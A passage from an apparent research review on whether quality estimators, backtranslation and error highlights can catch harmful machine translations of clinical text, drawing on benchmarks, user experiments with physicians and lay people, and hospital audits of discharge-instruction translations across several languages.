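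The 90% was also only an average. With dropout, the stretched intervals contained the human grade for 98% of English–Chinese translations but only 81% of Tamil–English ones, and they generally did worse for translations into English. For translations with a human grade of −1.5 or lower, the bad ones that a hospital most needs to catch, the figure was below 50%.

Calibrating each language pair separately closed the gap between languages, and the figures for dropout then ranged from 89% to 92%. Zerva and Martins tried the same remedy for quality, calibrating good and bad translations separately. The figure for the worst translations improved but stayed far below 90%. They suspect this is because nobody has graded a new translation yet, so the program has to assign it to a quality group by its predicted score. A bad translation with a high predicted score then gets the adjustment meant for good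 ones. A hospital can't calibrate separately for harmful translations as it can for Vietnamese, because it knows which patients speak Vietnamese but not which translations are harmful.

### Detection rates for different kinds of error

In 2021 and 2022, WMT ran competitions on detecting critical errors, and researchers have since turned to language models to detect them. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) tests compact models that could run on a phone or similar device. It describes critical errors as mistakes that change the meaning, such as hallucinations (content with no basis in the source), mismatched names and reversed negations. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) compares language models of different sizes. It reports that most existing detectors use only encoders and perform poorly on new subjects and long passages.

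Some newer test sets, such as the English–German SynCED-EnDe from 2025, contain equal numbers of translations with and without a critical error. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but it makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. The hypothetical estimator from the section on decision theory was right in about one of every seven alarms, because only 2% of the translations were harmful. In a balanced test, the same estimator would be right in eight of every nine.

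Complete hallucinations ought to be the easiest errors to detect, because the output has little to do with the source. A program can convert the source and the translation into vectors and check whether the two are close. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four such programs in 6,654 language directions by having them search for the correct translation of a sentence among all the sentences of a test set. The best one averaged 0.963, on a scale where 1 means the correct translation always ranked first and 0.5 is the score for ranking second. This suggests that vectors can separate a translation from unrelated text in many languages. But a translation that omits a "not" is still much closer to its source than any unrelated sentence, so it would probably pass.

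#### Names, dates and currencies

Errors in names and numbers are much harder to spot. In *Quality Fit for Purpose*, Cabeça, Buchicchio and colleagues (2023) built a test from translations by Unbabel, which translates customer service messages and other business texts. The test has 11,481 sentences, each with one known error, in eight language pairs, all from English. An estimator passes if it labels any of the wrong words BAD.

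They tested two estimators, one that Unbabel had trained on several million examples of its own annotated translations and a version of CometKiwi trained on public data. The table gives the average share of errors each one caught.

| Kind of error | Unbabel's estimator | CometKiwi version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong level of formality | 98% | 8% |
| Grammatical agreement | 97% | 82% |
| Date | 84% | 49% |
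| Text left untranslated | 80% | 51% |
| Country | 74% | 65% |
| Currency | 68% | 55% |
| City | 66% | 57% |
| Product or organisation | 49% | 49% |

Both estimators did well at catching errors in grammatical agreement, which a native reader would notice unaided. But they missed about half of the wrong product and organisation names, and a sentence with a wrong name can still be fluent. This is worrying for hospitals because drug names are product names. Results also varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Unbabel's estimator caught 98% of the currency errors in French but only 30% in Italian and 28% in Brazilian Portuguese.

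The test can't measure false alarms, because it records only one error per sentence. An estimator that labelled every word BAD would score 100%. Both estimators are several years old, and a current language model might do much better. The test has no category for negation or dosage, but the date results suggest that an estimator trained on general text can miss a changed number about half the time.

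### A literal mistake in a short sentence

Suppose a doctor types "Hold your insulin tonight." In clinical English, "hold" means to skip it. A system that uses a more familiar sense might produce "Mantenga su insulina esta noche", which a Spanish-speaking patient would read as an instruction to keep taking it.

The Spanish is grammatical, so a fluency check will not flag it. "Mantener" is a correct translation of "hold" in other contexts, such as holding a position or a temperature, so an estimator that compares the words in the two languages will find a plausible match for each one. The translation system may also have given this translation a high probability, and repeated runs may all make the same mistake.

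A longer passage might expose the mistake, since an instruction to keep taking insulin would look odd next to "You can't eat anything before your surgery." The doctor's four words contain no such contradiction, so catching the error requires knowledge of how doctors use "hold". Marmonier and colleagues suspect that estimators lack this kind of knowledge. A large language model may have it, particularly if the prompt includes the rest of the conversation or at least identifies the speaker as a doctor.

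An estimator may detect an error without giving the sentence a low score. xCOMET's formula gives a sentence with a single major error a span score of 0.80, even if that error reverses the whole message.

### Checking only the riskiest translations

Reviewers who have time to check only some translations need an estimator that ranks the dangerous ones first. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested several ways to do this on Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Three language models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3, each translated 15,493 passages into English.

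Metzger drew a sample of 3,000 translations that over-represented risky ones. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the errors with the help of a published human translation. An error was major if it materially changed the meaning, for example by reversing a negation, leaving out something essential or confusing who did what. By majority vote, 207 translations in the sample had a major error. Metzger estimates that 2.9% of translations in the full set had one.

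The same three models separately scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing the human version. The table shows what reviewers would find if they checked the translations with the lowest average scores.

| Share of translations reviewed | Major errors caught | Other translations reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 123 of 207 (59%) | 27 of 2,793 (1%) |
| 10% | 169 of 207 (82%) | 131 of 2,793 (5%) |
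| 20% | 196 of 207 (95%) | 404 of 2,793 (14%) |

At 10%, the ranking does better than the invented estimator, which caught 80% of harmful errors and wrongly stopped 10% of the other translations. Many of the false alarms weren't wasted effort either, since 262 of the 300 translations reviewed had some kind of error, though often a minor one.

But this comparison makes the scores look better than they are, because the same three models supplied the labels. If all three get a Pali phrase wrong in the same way, they will label a wrong translation as correct and also give it a high score.

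Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 translations by hand, deliberately including many borderline cases, and found 91 major errors. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing) was 0.92 with these labels and 0.97 with the models' own labels. Checking the 100 lowest-scoring translations would have caught 67 of the 91 errors, and checking the lowest 50 would have caught 43. Because 50 checks can't catch more than 50 errors, the second result can't be compared with the 82% in the larger sample. The scores clearly help identify errors, but how many they would catch in ordinary use is much less certain.

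The choice of sample probably inflated the results too. A cheaper ranking, based on how unusual the Pali was and how much the three translations differed, caught 71% of the major errors in the sample when reviewers checked 20%. Metzger estimates that it would catch 61% across all the translations.

#### The checker has to be stronger than the translator

Metzger repeated the scoring with models about as strong as the translators, and no model scored its own work. When reviewers checked 10% of the sample, the share of major errors caught fell from 82% to 61%. With the hand-made labels, the area under the curve was only 0.79. This is a serious limitation for a clinic that already translates with the strongest model available, because it has no stronger one to check the results.

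Other methods did worse than the strong models' scores. If reviewers checked 20% of all the translations, choosing them by comparing the vectors of the Pali and the English would catch an estimated 36% of major errors, compared with 20% if they chose at random. At the same level of review, backtranslation into Pali caught 67% of major errors in the sample, but the cheaper ranking had already caught 128 of the 139 errors that backtranslation found.

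#### From a ranked list to a fixed cut-off

In a live conversation, translations arrive one at a time and can't be ranked against each other, so a hospital would need a fixed cut-off score. Choosing one from the wording of a grading scale would be a mistake, because the models gave harmful translations lower scores than sound ones, but often not low scores in absolute terms. Translations with major errors averaged 69, compared with 87 for those with minor errors and 95 for sound ones. On the scale that WMT's graders use, 66 already means "good".

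Metzger also tried flagging a translation if any of the three strong models scored it at 60 or below. This flagged only 4.5% of the sample, and 80% of the flagged translations had major errors. But it missed 47% of the major errors. With a cut-off of 70, it missed 35%, and 71% of the flagged translations had major errors.

These passages were also longer than much of what people say in a clinic. Metzger excluded any with fewer than ten content words, so the study did not test sentences like "Hold your insulin tonight."

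### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

An estimator that works on one kind of text may fail on another. In *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, Giovannotti (2023) confirmed that conformal intervals for translation quality work best when new cases resemble the labelled ones.

Training data can greatly affect how many errors a trained estimator catches. In Unbabel's results, a version of CometKiwi trained on general text caught 8% of formality errors, while an estimator trained on the company's own annotations caught 98%. In a small trial by Metzger, a public version of CometKiwi ranked translations of Pali almost at random. The strong language models did much better. Measured against the models' own labels, the area under the curve was 0.98 for the most familiar passages and 0.96 for the least familiar. A general language model is therefore probably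 the safer choice for an unusual subject or language, as long as the hospital checks it on labelled examples.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested for false alarms on a much larger scale. They used nine estimators to score professional translations of the same sentences in 204 language varieties, covering 41,412 language directions. Because the translations are good, they should score close to 1. MetricX-24 had the highest overall average, 0.62, and CometKiwi-XL averaged 0.33. In 18% of directions, even the highest-scoring estimator averaged below 0.5. A system that withholds translations scoring below 0.5 would probably withhold a large share of good translations in those directions.

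Combining the estimators didn't solve the problem. The average of all nine was 0.46, because the weaker ones lowered it. A lower threshold for each affected language might help, but only if bad translations score even lower. The study didn't test this, because it included no bad translations.

The scores also depended on which languages an estimator officially supports. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, averaged 0.85 when it supported both languages, 0.65 when it supported only the language of the translation, and 0.41 when it supported only the source language. All nine estimators gave higher scores when they supported the language of the translation than when they supported only the source language. If an estimator doesn't support the patient's language, its scores are therefore likely to be less reliable for the doctor's instructions, which the doctor can't read in translation, than for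 the patient's answers.

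## Controlled experiments: people deciding whether to use a translation

An estimator's warning protects a patient only if someone acts on it sensibly. In the constructed example with 114 doubtful translations, flagging was better than withholding only if doctors rejected nearly all of the harmful ones. Experiments can show how close people come to rejecting that many. They also compare quality labels with other aids, such as backtranslations, highlighted errors and written explanations.

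### Physicians and discharge instructions

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a hospital's decision. Sixty-five physicians who read no Chinese were asked whether they would give a Chinese translation from Google Translate to a patient who reads only Chinese. The 28 sentences came from six real discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home from an emergency department. The selection favoured complicated sentences and words with several meanings, so errors were much more common than in ordinary instructions.

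Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation conveyed the meaning of the English and how much clinical risk it carried, from insignificant to life-threatening. They found 13 of the 28 translations inadequate, and nine carried at least a moderate risk.

Each participant judged all 28 sentences twice. The first time, they saw only the English and the Chinese. The second time, 30 physicians chosen at random also saw a quality label from an estimator, and the other 35 also saw a backtranslation by Google Translate. Each time, all participants answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The instructions told them to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the advice with the patient, and to ignore legal concerns. This may have made them more willing to hand over a doubtful translation.

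The estimator was a 2021 version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Its scores run from −1 to 1 and would mean little to a physician, so the researchers converted them to three labels. They chose the cut-offs using a bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences from simulated consultations. A translation scoring above 0.101 was labelled "The meaning of the translation is consistent with the source." One scoring from 0.072 to 0.101 was labelled as keeping most of the meaning, and one scoring lower as missing significant parts. The middle band is only 0.029 wide, so a small change in the score could move a translation from the best label to the worst.

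### Using the labels as thresholds

A hospital could use these labels to withhold translations automatically. The table shows what the bilingual physicians thought of the translations with each label.

| Label | Translations | Inadequate | Moderate risk | High risk | Life-threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most of the meaning | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Only some of the meaning | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
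| Total | 28 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

A strict system would release only the 14 of 28 translations labelled "consistent". Of these, four are inadequate and two carry a moderate risk. If a harmful error is one with at least a moderate risk, the selective risk falls from 32% to 14%. The system would also withhold five adequate translations.

A lenient system would withhold only the four translations with the lowest label. It would stop the life-threatening error but release seven of the nine risky translations, including both high-risk ones. Its selective risk would be 29%, hardly better than with no filter.

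The losses defined in the section on decision theory show which system is better. C is the loss from releasing a harmful translation, and W is the loss from withholding any translation.

| Policy | Total loss | Best when C/W is |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 9C | Below 2 |
| Withhold the lowest label | 7C + 4W | Never |
| Release only "consistent" | 2C + 14W | Between 2 and 7 |
| Withhold everything | 28W | Above 7 |

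A hospital that considers a harmful error more than seven times as bad as a call to an interpreter should therefore withhold all 28 translations. In ordinary discharge instructions, where harmful errors are rarer, the limit would be higher. The limit is also very uncertain because there are so few sentences. If one of the two risky translations labelled "consistent" had received a lower label, the limit would have been 13 instead of 7.

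### What the physicians decided

The main measure in the experiment was confidence-weighted accuracy. Each correct decision adds the physician's confidence divided by 5, and each wrong one subtracts it. The total is averaged over all sentences and multiplied by 100, so scores range from −100 (always wrong and fully confident) to 100 (always right and fully confident).

| Help | Score without help | Score with help |
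|---|---|---|
| Quality label | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Backtranslation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The improvement with the label was statistically significant, but the one with backtranslation was not. Even 19.6 is a low score. A physician who always reported a confidence of 4 would reach it by making the right decision 62% of the time. Handing over every translation labelled "consistent" and refusing the rest would have been right for 68% of the sentences (19 of 28), so the physicians may have done slightly worse than if they had followed the label mechanically.

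The near-zero change with backtranslation hides a large difference between good and bad translations. Compared with the label group, physicians who saw backtranslations were better at refusing inadequate translations but worse at accepting adequate ones. Mehandru and colleagues report the share of correct decisions for seven of the sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Correct with backtranslation | Correct with label |
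|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

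For the mistranslated antibiotic instruction, 94% of physicians refused the translation when they saw a backtranslation, but only about 53% did when they saw the label. Both high-risk translations had the middle label, which said that the translation "retains most of the meaning of the source". Many physicians evidently took that as permission to use the translation, although an instruction can keep most of its meaning and still give the wrong dose.

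The life-threatening translation had the lowest label, but six physicians, 20% of the label group, would still have given it to the patient. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) summarizes the experiment as showing that quality estimation generally improved physicians' reliance but failed to detect the most clinically severe errors. That is true of the two high-risk errors, but not of the life-threatening one, which the estimator flagged.

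A backtranslation gives a physician something concrete to object to. A human rendering of the Chinese epilepsy instruction begins "Your diagnosis is seizure of seizure", which would make any physician hesitate. But some of the advantage may come from physicians becoming more suspicious of all translations, because a backtranslation can make a good translation look odd. People who refuse more translations of every kind will also stop more of the bad ones. The lower score on adequate translations fits this explanation. A hospital might still accept the extra refusals if it has an interpreter available and considers errors very serious.

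The physicians preferred the estimator's label to backtranslation. On average, they rated their confidence in using the tool in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5 with the estimator and 1.6 with backtranslation. They most wanted a yes-or-no verdict, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories relevant to medicine.

The experiment covered one language pair, one translation system and 28 sentences, and no patients took part. Everyone first saw the sentences without help, so seeing them again may have contributed to the improvement. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the backtranslation group also saw them twice and barely improved. A current language model would probably assign better labels than an estimator from 2021, but physicians could still misread a label like "most of the meaning" or override a correct warning.

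### Lay people sharing health advice

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested a similar decision on people without medical training. They showed 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish some sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and analysed the answers of 72. Participants had to decide whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to check it. Each judged 20 translations, first unaided and then with one of four kinds of help, assigned at random:

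- highlights on the Spanish words that xCOMET had tagged as errors, coloured by severity
- a short assessment written by the language model Llama 3
- a backtranslation by Google Translate
- a table of AskQE's questions, with the answers from the original and from the backtranslation in one colour if they agreed and another if they differed

Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe to share, although five of those had small faults. The other ten needed review, nearly all because of a planted error that changed the meaning.

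| Help | Correct without help | Correct with help | Good translations shared | Bad translations held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

The last two columns show decisions made with help. Every kind of help except the highlights significantly improved accuracy. The question table did significantly better than the highlights and the written assessment, but not significantly better than backtranslation. Some of its lead may be due to chance, because the people who received it had already done best without help.

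Without help, participants held back only 51% of the bad translations, about the same as chance. Even with the question table, they would have shared 31% of them. At the rates achieved with the table, people checking the 1,000 translations in the constructed example would stop about 14 of the 20 harmful ones and about 149 sound ones. The invented estimator did better, stopping 16 harmful translations and 98 sound ones. In practice, people who rarely saw an error would probably become less suspicious and stop fewer translations, both harmful and sound.

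Highlights on Spanish words are of little use to someone who can't read Spanish, and one participant called them useless for that reason. People also corrected fewer of their mistakes with highlights than with the written assessment. Those shown highlights first judged a bad translation safe 95 times and corrected themselves 29 times. Those given the written assessment corrected 45 of 85 such mistakes.

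But the written assessments also led participants to reverse 31 of their 131 correct decisions to share a good translation, compared with 10 of 125 in the backtranslation group. One participant explained why the assessments were helpful: "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Participants rated the assessments 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as backtranslations and question tables, although the assessments raised accuracy only about half as much.

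Backtranslation helped more here than it had with the physicians, whose overall score it barely changed. The kinds of errors involved probably explain much of the difference. Ki and colleagues used human translations with small planted changes, so a backtranslation would usually read much like the original except at the error. Google's translations of clinical notes may have produced odd wording even where the meaning was right, which makes a serious error harder to pick out.

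### Confidence without better translations

Backtranslation can also make people more confident in a translation without improving it. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, for example to send a hotel a special request. Participants typed in English, saw the translation, and could reword the English until they were satisfied.

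Depending on the form, the screen also showed a backtranslation, paraphrases of the English, highlights on English words that an estimator linked to likely errors, or a combination of these. Participants rated their confidence in the result from 1 to 5. Czech and Estonian speakers then graded the translations from 2,486 completed forms on a similar scale.

Showing a backtranslation raised confidence by 0.6 points but had no significant effect on the quality of the translations. When people had only a backtranslation, confidence averaged 4.15 and quality 4.24. When they had only the highlights, confidence averaged 2.84, but quality was almost as high at 4.13. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14.

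Rewording sometimes helped. The system translated "English" in "I teach my son English" as the Czech word for an Englishman, and the participant fixed this by writing "English language". Another participant made a translation worse by writing that an ID was "out of date" instead of "has expired", because the system translated "out of date" as obsolete.

Zouhar and colleagues compared final versions with earlier drafts by people who had only a backtranslation to guide them. On average, the final translations matched the typed text better, by 0.33 points, but the typed text matched the intended message less well, by 0.24 points. The translations' match with the intended message improved by only 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant. A doctor who keeps simplifying a warning until the backtranslation looks right could lose part of the warning in the same way.

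Speed may also lead people to trust a system more than they should. Participants trusted a fast Czech system as much as a slower one (3.73 and 3.70), even though the slower system's translations were better (4.33 and 4.19). Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the quick responses may have made up for the lower quality.

The highlights in this experiment were unreliable. They came from a simple estimator that relied mainly on the translation system's probabilities and had an F1 score between 0.14 and 0.37 for finding wrong words. Better highlights on the English side might therefore still help, and they are worth testing because a doctor can at least read the marked words.

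### Obeying and ignoring highlights

Highlights may be more useful to someone who can read the translation, such as an officer reading a suspect's answers in English. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Han, Balepur and colleagues tested this with 45 people who had varying knowledge of French. Participants heard French sentences, saw English machine translations, and chose which sentences to have professionally retranslated. A program then used the resulting English passage to answer a question.

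A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence the participant had sent for retranslation. A wrong answer lost 6 points. In a four-sentence passage, the deduction was 3 points per sentence, so the 18-point difference between a correct answer and a wrong one was six times the deduction for a retranslation. One group had no help, another saw the system's French transcript, and a third saw likely errors highlighted in the English.

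| Help | Correct answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

The highlight group had the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often sent off any sentence containing a highlight. Han and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but whether it is a mistake depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer had lost about 16 points instead of 6, and everyone had behaved the same way, the highlight group would have scored higher than the group with no help. For a question about drug allergies, a doctor may be right to call an interpreter at every highlight.

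These highlights were probably better than a live estimator's, since xCOMET could compare the translation with a correct English version. In a clinic, people who followed every highlight would also miss the errors the estimator had not marked.

Whether the transcript helped depended on how well people knew French. Those with intermediate French averaged 56.7 points with it and 30.0 without help. Fluent speakers did worse with it, averaging 54.2 compared with 71.0 without help, perhaps because they read the transcript instead of listening carefully. Each of these groups had only four to seven people, so the differences may not hold up in a larger experiment.

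#### Professional editors

Professional editors read both languages, so they have less reason to follow highlights blindly. *QE4PE* still found that highlights changed how much they edited, in opposite directions for the two languages it tested. English–Italian editors changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while English–Dutch editors changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. With only three editors for each language and type of highlight, personal habits may explain some of these differences.

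The researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, for example by negating statements or changing numbers. Editors who saw highlights changed 16% to 20% more of these errors than editors who didn't. Yet most editors said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others stopped paying attention to the highlights after noticing errors that weren't highlighted.

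The physicians and the editors both misjudged which help was useful. The physicians had more confidence in a label that let many serious errors through, and the editors dismissed highlights that probably helped them catch a few more errors. A hospital that tests a warning system should count the errors staff catch as well as ask whether they like it.

One type of highlight in *QE4PE*, based on how much the translation system's word probabilities varied under dropout, marked all 13 planted errors. The test was probably too easy, though, because the system was scoring words that people had inserted rather than its own errors.

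### Comparing texts and learning from mistakes

People might learn from experience when to distrust a translation, but only if they find out about their mistakes. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors learned after each message whether they had picked the right picture. Those who had seen misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English. But comparing the two did not help people without high proficiency in Spanish.

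Han and colleagues found a similar pattern over their 16 questions. People with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, but those with only basic French did not, and tended to send more sentences for retranslation to avoid the penalty. Awkward or incomplete English was among the easiest signs of error to learn. A doctor has even less chance to learn, because nobody tells them after each sentence whether the patient understood it correctly.

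A difficult source text makes comparison harder still. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people source texts next to two kinds of translation, one produced by a language model to be easy to read and the other revised by the researchers to keep more of the original content. Participants rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but ratings did not reliably differ for complex literary and philosophical prose. Showing the source beside the translation may therefore be of little help when the source is a consent form or legal warning that the reader finds hard to follow in any language.

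### The person who receives the translation

All these experiments tested people who had to judge a translation, but none tested whether a patient was better off as a result. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* comes closer by testing what readers understood. Healthy adults in London who speak Bengali or Sylheti and have limited English received either a machine translation or a professional translation of a booklet about cancer treatment. The machine translation had 11 errors that changed the meaning, and the professional translation had one.

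Only 19 of the 121 participants understood the aim of the treatment after reading the booklet, and the type of translation made no difference. This doesn't show that the 11 errors were harmless, because understanding was so poor with either version that the test had little chance of detecting any damage from them. The abstract also does not report whether any of the errors affected the passage about the aim. Participants saw no quality warnings, and no treatment of their own depended on the booklet.

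None of these experiments put police officers or suspects in their usual roles. An officer who questions a suspect sends some translations and receives others, and needs different help for each. A backtranslation can help the officer check a question translated from English into Spanish. It can't help with the suspect's answer, because translating the English back would only produce more Spanish. Ki and colleagues note that people who read only the translation would need a different design, with explanations in their own language and questions based on a backtranslation, but they left that experiment to future work.

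## Audits and surveys: machine translation in hospitals

To choose a sensible threshold for withholding translations, a hospital needs to know how often its translations contain harmful errors. Audits estimate this rate better than benchmarks, which use deliberately hard texts, or experiments, in which researchers plant errors or pick awkward sentences. In an audit, bilingual reviewers check machine translations of the kind of text patients receive, and someone judges how much harm each error could do.

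### Harm rates in discharge instructions

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) took 100 discharge instructions that emergency department staff had typed for individual patients. The researchers deliberately included many that changed a patient's medicines. Google Translate translated all 647 sentences into Spanish and Chinese, and bilingual translators translated the results back into English. Clinicians then compared the two English versions and rated the potential harm of each error.

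Google's system has changed since then, so the overall rates are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between kinds of sentence are probably more lasting. The table shows how many translations could have caused clinically significant or life-threatening harm. A sentence can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of sentence | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
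| Diagnosis or test results | 5 of 307 (2%) | 16 of 307 (5%) |
| When to come back | 2 of 107 (2%) | 10 of 107 (9%) |
| Follow-up appointments | 8 of 160 (5%) | 19 of 160 (12%) |
| Medicines | 5 of 82 (6%) | 13 of 82 (16%) |
| Any sentence with a spelling or grammar slip | 4 of 44 (9%) | 11 of 44 (25%) |
| All sentences | 15 of 647 (2%) | 50 of 647 (8%) |

Careless English caused some of the errors. One clinician meant "low back strain" but typed "low back stain", and the Spanish version described a patch on the back. The mistake was harmless, but a spellchecker would not have caught it. The Chinese version of a hastily punctuated list of three medicines omitted the name Valium and left an instruction to "take 5 mg muscle spasm" every eight hours.

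The word "hold", used in the invented insulin example, caused a real error in both languages. A clinician had told a patient in writing to "Hold the kidney medicine" until the patient could speak to the kidney doctor. The Spanish translation meant "keep the medication", and the Chinese meant "keep taking" it. The reviewers rated both errors as potentially life-threatening.

Chow's rule can be applied to these counts. The 100 sheets averaged 0.15 harmful sentences each in Spanish and 0.5 in Chinese, and one call to an interpreter covers a whole sheet. For Spanish, handing out every sheet unchecked is therefore better than calling an interpreter for every patient only if a harmful error is less than about 7 times as bad as a call. For Chinese, it must be less than twice as bad. This assumes that interpreters make no harmful errors.

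### Seven languages

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) translated 20 common discharge instructions into seven languages spoken in Los Angeles. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, explained in English what each translation meant.

The meaning survived in 94% of the Spanish ratings, 90% of the Tagalog, 83% of the Korean, 82% of the Chinese and 78% of the Vietnamese, but in only 68% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian. The Spanish and Chinese figures are very close to those of Khoong and colleagues, who used professional translators. Armenian and Farsi had just two volunteers each, so those rates are rough. They also measure whether meaning was lost, which is not always harmful.

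In Armenian, advice to take ibuprofen as needed for pain became advice to take an "anti-tank missile" as needed, an error that a patient would notice. An error in Chinese was more dangerous. The English said that the patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high and that the patient should stop taking it until a doctor had reviewed the results. The Chinese said that the patient had a high soybean level and had to stop taking soybean, so a patient could follow the instruction and keep taking Coumadin.

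The researchers also found a layout error. Farsi is written from right to left, but the first Farsi worksheet came out from left to right, which made it illegible. A doctor who doesn't know Farsi could easily hand over such a page, and an estimator that checks only the text, not the printed page, would miss the error too.

### Comparison with professional translators

Professional translators also make mistakes, so a fair audit has to check their work in the same way. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) did this with 34 instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators graded the AI and professional translations without knowing which was which.

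The machine translations came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a conventional translation system. The hospital's language staff had preferred it to a large language model in a small trial, and the hospital's informatics leaders worried that a language model might invent content. The table shows the share of sections, and of complete instructions, with at least one error that could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

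| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Instructions, machine | Instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

One translation used "test tube" for a child's nasogastric tube (a feeding tube that runs through the nose to the stomach) in a warning to check the tube's position before each feed. Another left out the instruction to take rescue medicine when an illness starts to get worse. "Changes in sensation" after surgery was translated as "changes in poetry".

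The absolute rates are hard to compare with the 2% and 8% from 2019, because the graders assessed whole sections rather than single sentences and also counted delays in care. They were evidently strict, since they found such errors in 59% of the professionals' Chinese instructions. The gap between the two columns is more informative, because the same person graded both versions of each instruction.

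Because of that gap, the earlier use of Chow's rule also needs correcting. If the alternative to the machine is a translator who also makes errors, withholding a machine translation reduces errors only by the difference between the two. In Chinese, the professional translations had 48 fewer sections with impactful errors, or about 1.4 fewer per instruction. The difference per instruction was 1.2 in Vietnamese and 3.4 in Somali. In Spanish there was no difference, so by this measure a family would have gained nothing by waiting for a professional translation. The Spanish result is somewhat uncertain, because the machine's errors were spread over eight instructions and the professionals' over four, a difference that could be due to chance.

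Language alone is thus a strong predictor of harm, and it is easy to record. A hospital could withhold every Somali translation from this system without using an estimator. An estimator is worth adding only if it can distinguish good translations from bad ones within a language, for instance by identifying the 59% of Vietnamese sections that were safe to release.

For Spanish, the machine translations matched the professional ones on adequacy and severity of errors but were less fluent, averaging 3.82 out of 5 compared with 4.20. An estimator that mostly detects bad writing would flag many harmless Spanish translations.

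#### Letting a professional correct the machine

A hospital can also have a translator edit the machine's output. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025), Brewster and colleagues found that the edited translations were as good as professional ones, and often better, in every language tested. For Armenian, the edited translations scored 3.9 for overall quality and the professional ones 3.6. Editing took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch.

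This makes it more practical to withhold doubtful translations, because they can go to an editor who needs less than half the time. But the hospital still needs someone available who reads the language, and few hospitals have an editor who reads Somali on duty at night.

### Audits of language models

Audits of large language models have mostly been smaller. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Each tool translated four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and a hospital translator for each language graded the results.

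Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian sets and one of the four Portuguese sets. The errors were in abbreviations and in explanations of the diagnosis or results. The translators found nothing harmful in Vietnamese, and nothing harmful from ChatGPT-4 in any language. The ChatGPT-4 result is encouraging, but it is based on only 12 translated texts. If a fifth of its translations contained a harmful error, there would still be about a 7% chance of finding none in 12.

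Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but were less accurate in Russian. For Chinese, this is a clear improvement on the 2019 figure of 81%, if the two studies judged accuracy in the same way.

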